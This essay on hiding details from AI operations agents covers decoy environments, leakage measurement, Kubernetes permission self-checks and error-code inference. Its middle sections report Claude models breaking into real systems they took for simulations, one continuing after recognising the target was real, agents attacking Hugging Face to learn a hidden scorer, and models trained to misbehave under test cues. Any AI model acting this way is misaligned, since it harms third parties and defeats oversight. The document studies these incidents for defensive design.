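Santos-Grueiro tested the method on two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, with simple stand-ins for test cues. Each model had learned to misbehave under one version of a cue. It agreed with a flat-earther but not a scientist, wrote insecure code in one year but not another, or revealed a memorised secret when debug mode was on. With Qwen, strong training pressure stopped the false agreement and the leak but had no effect on the insecure code. With Llama, all three problems disappeared at some level of pressure, but each returned at some higher level. He claims only that the method makes such behaviour harder to sustain,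 and he didn't test whether it hides the cues in a realistic evaluation.

A convincing copy could also cause problems for an operations agent, because an agent that can't distinguish staging from production loses a good reason to be careful in production. This would be harmless if the agent treated every system as live, but nothing in the training ensures that it will.

### A real system taken for a test

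An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

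| Model | What it believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | In all four, it eventually recognised that the target was real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. | It continued the attack, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of live data. |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation. | It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. |
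| An internal research model, one run | It assumed that its targets were simulated, then realised that one was real. | It broke into a company's application and stopped when it realised. |

Mythos 5 came close to recognising that it was on the real internet. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities for its secure connections and took the machines' date, 2026, as proof. When automated scanners installed its package, it assumed that they were part of the exercise.

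Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models did what the exercise asked under a false belief. That account fits Mythos 5 and most of the research model's run, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model had recognised that its target was real. Anthropic says that a model in this position assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. It also warns against reading much into the differences between the models, because this wasn't a controlled comparison.

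Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope, but it didn't test this. Blocking the connection would have kept them offline whatever they believed. The shop's harness could start an agent in a copy only after confirming that the copy can't reach the live cluster.

Secrecy about a test can also attract an agent's attention. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents seemed to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July mainly to learn how a hidden scorer worked.

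### Whether deception costs trust

One objection to decoys is that a model which has learned to expect deception will later doubt true statements. Suppose nine in ten of the shop's incidents run on perfect copies and the team always tells the agent that the system is live. That statement then carries no information. Even when the agent is working on the live system, its best estimate is a 90% chance that the system is a copy, and it may take risks accordingly.

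Anthropic's incidents are related but don't demonstrate a loss of trust, since the models erred partly by trusting a false statement. Anthropic also points out that test environments commonly include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. More convincing decoys make this problem worse by weakening the signs that should lead an agent to stop.

Some models already object to such deception. Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who asked Claude Code to help edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused at first, partly because this would trick models, but agreed after the researcher explained why the work mattered. The Opus 4.5 preview refused even after the explanation. This anecdote is about willingness to help and doesn't show that either model trusted people less afterwards.

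One reply is that an agent that starts each incident afresh can't remember earlier lies. This is only partly reassuring, since some agents keep notes between incidents, and public accounts of decoys can end up in the text that trains later models. Another reply is that models suspect tests anyway, so one more decoy changes little. That may excuse one company's use of decoys, but it's a poor argument for using them across a whole industry.

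A team can withhold which incidents run on copies without lying to the agent. It can say that some do, that it won't identify them, and that the agent should treat every system as live. People accept fire drills on similar terms. The agent may become more suspicious in general, but it doesn't have to disbelieve anything the team has told it. OpenAI's method goes further because it can replay a conversation without adding any claim about whether the conversation is real.

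Some tests work only if the agent lacks certain information, and a team may decide that a false statement is justified in those tests. The team could still reserve one message that it never uses falsely, such as a harness notice before a database deletion saying that the database is live. If the notice appeared before every live deletion, its absence would reveal that the database was a copy. The team would therefore have to omit the notice before some live deletions too, and rely on enforcement in those cases.

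## How hidden details are inferred, and when hiding them still pays

An agent can infer hidden details from an error message or a refusal, just as it can infer from a missing notice that a system is a copy. Before hiding a detail, a team needs to know how much of it the agent could work out anyway, and whether hiding the rest is worth the trouble.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is the information about a hidden fact that an observer gains from what it can see. To calculate it, take the agent's uncertainty about the fact before it looks and subtract the uncertainty that remains, on average, afterwards. Uncertainty here means entropy, the measure that Conant and Ashby applied to outcomes, in units called bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit. If $D$ is the hidden detail and $O$ is what the agent observes, the leakage is

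$$I(D;O) = H(D) - H(D\mid O)$$

Suppose the shop hides twelve yes-or-no facts about the agent's permissions, such as whether it may patch a deployment or read a secret. If each answer has even odds and none depends on another, the twelve carry 12 bits. But a model that learned about Kubernetes in training can often do better than a coin toss. If it can guess each answer with 90% confidence, each carries only

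$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and all twelve carry about 5.6 bits. The agent then makes five informative calls, each of which settles one permission.

| | Even odds | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty at the start | 12 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Leakage from five calls | 5 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Uncertainty left | 7 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Chance of guessing the other seven correctly | Under 1% | 48% |

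An agent that guesses hidden details well ends up knowing more than one that guesses poorly, even though less information leaks to it. A low leakage figure can therefore mean that the agent could already guess most of what was hidden.

Real permissions also tend to come in bundles. Kubernetes has ready-made roles, including "view", which can read most objects in a namespace but not secrets, and "edit", which can change most objects and also read secrets. If the agent believed that its account had one of these two roles, it could infer "edit" from a single successful patch and would then seem to have the answers to all twelve questions. At the shop, one of those answers would be wrong, because the team wrote its own role, which allows patches but not reading secrets.

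Leakage also doesn't measure consequences, so one bit about access to secrets counts the same as one bit about whether the agent may list old log files.

### Zero leakage

The strictest standard is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For an operations agent, this means that the agent's view must be the same whatever the hidden detail is. For any requests $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and any two possible values $d$ and $d'$ of the detail,

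$$o(a_1, \dots, a_n; d) = o(a_1, \dots, a_n; d')$$

where $o$ is everything the agent sees in reply. The standard covers every series of requests the agent could make, including ones it has never tried. A team that measures leakage on last month's incidents and finds none may only have an agent that didn't ask.

According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, noninterference has been quite successful as a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified information. These systems can let information flow one way, so that an unclassified system can send a report to a secret one and get nothing back. An agent can similarly file a ticket in a system it can't read, but to repair checkout it has to see what its changes do.

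By this standard, hiding permissions from an agent that uses them is nearly impossible. The harness could answer every patch with "submitted", even when the role doesn't allow it, but the agent would find out as soon as it checked whether payments had recovered.

Infrastructure is a little easier to hide. Suppose payroll runs on the same machines as checkout and slows it down on the last working day of each month. To meet the standard, the team would have to give payroll its own machines, which checkout could never use even when they were idle, and few shops would pay for that to hide a payroll run.

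Even then, the leakage formula might not give zero. Customers may spend more on payday, so a busy checkout would still suggest that payroll was running, even though payroll had no effect on it. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean draws a related distinction between information that flows from one place to another and information that two places merely share. He also shows that handling the causes properly in a formal model is very tricky. Even if the shop uses separate machines to stop the flow, an agent that knows the date can still guess when payroll is running.

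### Asking the cluster about one's own account

Kubernetes deliberately lets accounts check their permissions directly. An account can ask the cluster whether it may perform a particular action, for example with the `can-i` command documented in Kubernetes' *kubectl auth*. Red Hat's *Authorization APIs* explains that "users should always be able to check whether they can perform an action".

Kubernetes' *SelfSubjectRulesReview* describes another request, which lists the actions that the caller can perform in a namespace. The list may be incomplete, depending on how the server authorises requests and on any errors. It is meant for showing or hiding options in an interface and helping people understand their own permissions. Other software shouldn't use it to decide what to allow, partly because a saved list may still include permissions that have since been removed.

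By default, every authenticated account has this ability. Canonical, which publishes its own version of Kubernetes, confirms that this includes service accounts. Even if the shop's team left the agent's role out of the prompt and stopped it from reading role definitions, the agent could still get most or all of the twelve answers with one call. The call wouldn't show who else has access or which patches a separate policy check would reject.

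Another default role lets every authenticated account see which types of object the cluster supports, including types that the shop's own software has added. A type called `PayrollRun` would reveal the payroll system before the agent had read any logs. Kubernetes' *Harden Default RBAC Discovery ClusterRole(Binding)s* proposed removing this access for callers who hadn't logged in, but an agent with a service account would keep it because it is logged in.

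According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may stop working if a team removes these default permissions. Kubernetes restores them whenever its main server starts, unless somebody turns that feature off. Removing them would also make failures harder to diagnose. After a failed patch, an agent can use self-review to quickly check whether its account lacks a permission or something else went wrong. Without self-review, it has to try things and see what fails.

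Closing this channel in the harness is safer. An agent whose only tool for changes is `roll_back_checkout`, and whose read tools don't accept arbitrary requests, can't query the cluster about its account. The harness can do it instead. Code from one Kubernetes tool server, available on Glama, checks whether the current account may perform an action before trying it. If the server has no connection for making this check, the function reports that the action is allowed. This default is acceptable only if the cluster checks the actual request afterwards.

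The harness's replies still gradually reveal the role. Microsoft accepts this in its Azure agent, which requests authorisation in scheduled and autonomous runs as well as in chats. Hiding the limit would mean letting the agent fail without explanation, and the administrator wouldn't know that anyone was waiting for authorisation.

### "Forbidden" and "not found"

Web services reply to requests with numbered codes. Code 403 means the server refuses the request, and 404 means it can't find what the caller asked for. If a service returned 403 for private items and 404 for missing ones, anyone could find out whether a private item exists by requesting it.

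GitHub prevents this leak by returning the same error code for private resources as for missing ones. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API*, a request for a private resource without proper authentication gets a 404, so the reply doesn't confirm that a private repository exists.

This makes failures harder to diagnose. For one common kind of access token, the caller has to check the token's permissions, its owner's permissions, whether it covers the right repository and the right owner, and whether it has expired or been revoked. An extra slash at the end of the address also produces a 404, as does a request type the address doesn't support. With some apps, the organisation may have blocked the app, and the app's owner can't see that. If the shop's agent gets a 404 when it looks up the latest change to checkout, somebody may have deleted the repository, which would be an emergency,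 or the agent's token may have expired.

Software can do damage when it infers too much from a 404 ("not found") reply. On 5 June 2026, a fault at GitHub caused 0.11% of authenticated API requests to return 404 incorrectly for 70 minutes. GitHub's *Auth issue resulting in API impacts* (2026) reports that its integrations with Slack and Microsoft Teams interpreted this as a lasting loss of access and removed some users' channel subscriptions. About 2% of all such subscriptions disappeared, affecting roughly 12% of the organisations that had any. Separate codes for "not found" and "forbidden" might not have prevented this, because a false "forbidden" could have misled the integrations just as badly. But an operations agent could also delete things in response to an ambiguous reply.

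GitHub hides less in other cases. For some tokens with insufficient permissions, it returns an error indicating that the resource isn't accessible with that token. The reply can also include a line listing the permissions the request needs, such as `contents=read`. An agent can pass this line on to someone who can grant access.

S3, Amazon's cloud storage service, stores files ("objects") in containers called "buckets". It uses separate codes or combines them into one, depending on the caller's permissions. The table is based on AWS's *HeadObject*, which covers requests for an object's details without its contents.

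| The object | Caller may list the bucket | Caller may not list the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and the caller may read it | Details returned | Details returned |
| Exists, but the caller may not read it | 403 | 403 |
| Doesn't exist | 404 | 403 |

AWS re:Post's *Why Does S3 Return 403 Instead of 404* explains that a caller without permission to list a bucket can't tell whether an object is missing or merely off limits. However, a 404 for a missing object reveals that the caller is allowed to list the bucket.

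The agent might look for last night's backup of the shop's orders database and get a 403 error, which could mean that the backup is missing or that the agent lacks permission to read it. A missing backup is urgent, but the team may have blocked access on purpose. Permission to list the bucket would let the agent find out, but it would also reveal the name of every object there. An abstraction layer could instead report only whether last night's backup exists.

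The wrong status code can also break software that isn't probing for hidden details. In *Bug #38638*, a user reports that Ceph, a storage system that imitates S3, returned a 403 for objects that didn't exist, even though the policy allowed everyone to do everything. The data-processing system Hadoop then failed to write its files. AWS returned a 404 under the same policy. Ceph's response was a bug, but deliberately returning the same code for missing and forbidden objects can cause similar failures in programs that check whether a name is free.

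A customer can't close every channel of this kind. According to AWS's *HeadBucket*, anyone who asks about a bucket gets its location, whatever their permissions, because the caller needs the location to send a properly signed request to the right region. If the shop considers the location sensitive, it has to block these requests in the harness or keep the bucket's name from the agent. Blocking them could stop an agent from noticing that a program is calling the wrong region.

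### Refusals that only some accounts can read

Some AWS services return the reason for a refusal as an encoded message, which only callers with a separate permission can decode. AWS's *DecodeAuthorizationMessage* explains that the details may include privileged information that the caller shouldn't see.

The decoded message identifies the account, the action and the resource. It also shows whether a policy explicitly denied the request or no policy allowed it. If no policy allowed it, somebody may have forgotten to grant the permission, and an agent making a repair should ask for it. An explicit denial is more likely to be deliberate, and the agent should usually stop.

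The decoded message can reveal infrastructure details too. In AWS's example, a user tries to stop a virtual machine, and the message includes a label naming the machine's environment. An agent that could decode every refusal it received might collect many such labels.

Encoding the message adds a delay, because the agent has to pass it to somebody who is allowed to decode it, and they must do so before it expires. The harness could decode the message faster with its own account, then tell the agent either "ask for access" or "don't try this again" without revealing the labels. Only certain AWS operations return encoded messages, though, so for the others the team has to find out why access was denied another way.

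Even a complete explanation of why a request failed may not show whose permission was missing. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asks for a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. A junior employee's request might fail because the employee's role does not allow it, even though the agent's account does. A good reply would identify whose permission is missing, but this would also reveal a little more about the system.

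### What military databases did about inference

Designers of military databases dealt with similar problems decades ago. In a multilevel database, every record has a classification, and users see only the records their clearance covers. The inference problem is that users can sometimes deduce a secret record from the ones they are allowed to see.

Suppose a clerk without clearance can see that a plane holds 20 tonnes, that it has 12 tonnes of capacity left and that the listed cargo weighs 3 tonnes. The clerk can combine these figures, each harmless alone, to work out that the plane is carrying another 5 tonnes of unlisted cargo.

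Hiding a whole record causes another problem. The clerk can't see flight 127, which is secret, and tries to add a new flight under that number. If the database refuses, it reveals that a hidden flight 127 exists. If it accepts and overwrites the old record, it destroys the secret data. To avoid both, it must keep two records under the same number at different classification levels, which database designers call polyinstantiation.

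The designers can also put a false record, called a cover story, at the lower level in advance. The clerk reads that flight 127 is carrying 5 tonnes of spare parts, the weights add up, and nobody tries to reuse the flight number.

Both answers have side effects. Cleared users see two versions of flight 127 and need a rule for deciding which is true, and a report that counts flights may count it twice. If the flight moves to another day, somebody has to update the cover story as well. A ground crew that believes the cover story may handle 5 tonnes of explosives like spare parts.

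The same choices arise in the shop's cluster. Kubernetes can make a program reachable through a fixed port number on every machine, and programs in all namespaces share one set of numbers. The agent asks for port 30443 for checkout, but the hidden payroll service already uses it. The harness has several options:

- It can pass on the refusal, which reveals that something uses the port.
- It can quietly assign another port and translate the number whenever the agent mentions it. This resembles polyinstantiation, and it will confuse any engineer who follows the agent's notes and finds payroll on port 30443.
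- It can invent a reason, such as maintenance until 18:00. The agent may then leave the repair until 18:00 and fail again.

The first option seems best, with a short reply telling the agent that the port is unavailable and that it should choose another. The reply reveals a little, but all of it is true. Giving invented details to an agent with live tools is riskier than giving them to a clerk, because the agent can check them. For example, it could check the fake links that some tools add to network configurations.

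### A rule for deciding

Since most useful systems leak, a team has to decide which details are still worth hiding. Simple cost-benefit reasoning suggests a rule. Let $h$ be the expected harm that the team avoids if the agent never learns a detail, $q$ the chance that the agent infers it anyway, and $c$ the expected cost of the agent's ignorance, including slower repairs and wrong guesses. Hiding the detail avoids the harm only if the agent fails to infer it, so the team should withhold it when

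$$(1-q)h > c$$

The value of $h$ should reflect the enforcement already in place. If the token at PocketOS had been narrower, for example, there would have been little reason to hide the storage volume's name. Better enforcement usually makes withholding less valuable.

The table applies the rule to four details at the shop. The numbers are illustrative, with harm and cost in dollars a year.

| Detail | $q$ | $h$ | $(1-q)h$ | $c$ | Decision |
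|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card provider's key | 0.05 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 200 | Withhold |
| The port that payments uses | 0.90 | 100 | 10 | 3,000 | Disclose |
| The agent's own role | 0.99 | 2,000 | 20 | 500 | Disclose |
| The payroll database's address | 0.60 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 400 | Withhold |

There could be a 2% chance each year that a hijacked agent leaks the key, which would cost $1 million. The agent loses little by not having the key if a credential broker uses it for the agent. Hiding the key is then worthwhile unless the agent has at least a 99% chance of getting it anyway.

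Hiding the port, by contrast, would keep the agent from finding the transposed digits and would hardly hinder an attacker. With these figures, hiding it would make sense only if the team expected more than $30,000 of harm a year.

The role figures assume that the agent can send its own requests to Kubernetes and so learn its role through self-review. If it works only through an abstraction layer, $q$ might fall to 0.5. Hiding the role would then save $1,000 at a cost of $500, so hiding it would become the better choice. But the cost might rise if the agent had both a broad tool and a narrow one, since most models in the privilege-label experiment made better first choices when they could see which was which.

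Hiding the payroll address is worthwhile only while $q$ is below 0.9. If the agent can read the whole cluster's logs and network settings, $q$ is probably higher than that. The team would have to restrict what the agent can read before removing the address from the prompt became worthwhile.

For a detail that no repair needs, such as who on the security team reviews changes, $c$ is close to zero. Leaving out the detail is therefore worthwhile even if the benefit is small.

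### Where the rule can go wrong

The chance of inference isn't fixed. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of working out the payroll address in each session, and it keeps notes. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it has found the address after $n$ of them is

$$q_n = 1 - 0.9^n$$

This is about 61% after nine sessions and passes the 90% break-even point after 22. The team can slow the increase by deleting the notes or using new stand-ins for hostnames in each incident, but an attacker who collects the agent's output could keep their own notes.

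A more capable model may also need fewer clues. Models with web search identified many interview speakers after a standard tool had removed their names, and newer models are better at recognising tests. A team that replaces its model should therefore estimate $q$ again.

The harm $h$ is harder to estimate, because there seems to be no measurement of how much damage operations agents do with a particular piece of knowledge. The team can avoid guessing by working out how large the harm would have to be:

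$$h > \frac{c}{1-q}$$

With $q$ at 0.99 and $c$ at $500, the answer for the agent's role is $50,000 a year. The team may not know the true figure, but it can probably judge whether $50,000 is believable for an account that can patch deployments in one namespace.

The rule also considers each detail separately, which is a mistake, as the cargo example shows. The payroll database's address and the day payroll runs may each be safe to reveal alone, but together they give an attacker a target and a time. The team should apply the rule to groups of details that an attacker could combine.

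The most serious weakness is that $q$ counts only correct inferences. Suppose payroll reads the orders database every month to calculate sales bonuses, and the agent is allowed to edit that database's access rules. The agent sees connections from an address it doesn't recognise, mistakes them for an attack and blocks them, so the staff don't get paid on time. If there is a 2% chance of this each year and it would cost $100,000, the expected cost is $2,000. Adding that to the $400 in the table brings $c$ to $2,400, which is more than the $1,600 the team saves by hiding the address.

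An agent or an engineer can also infer the wrong permissions from a label. Customers of Microsoft's agent can choose a permission level called Reader, which sounds read-only. According to Microsoft, an agent at this level still has a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the account that holds the customer's Azure resources.

The shop's team could prevent most of the harm in the payroll example without revealing the address. As with the hidden scanner, the harness could label the connections as an internal service and name a team to ask, which would give the agent a reason not to block them.
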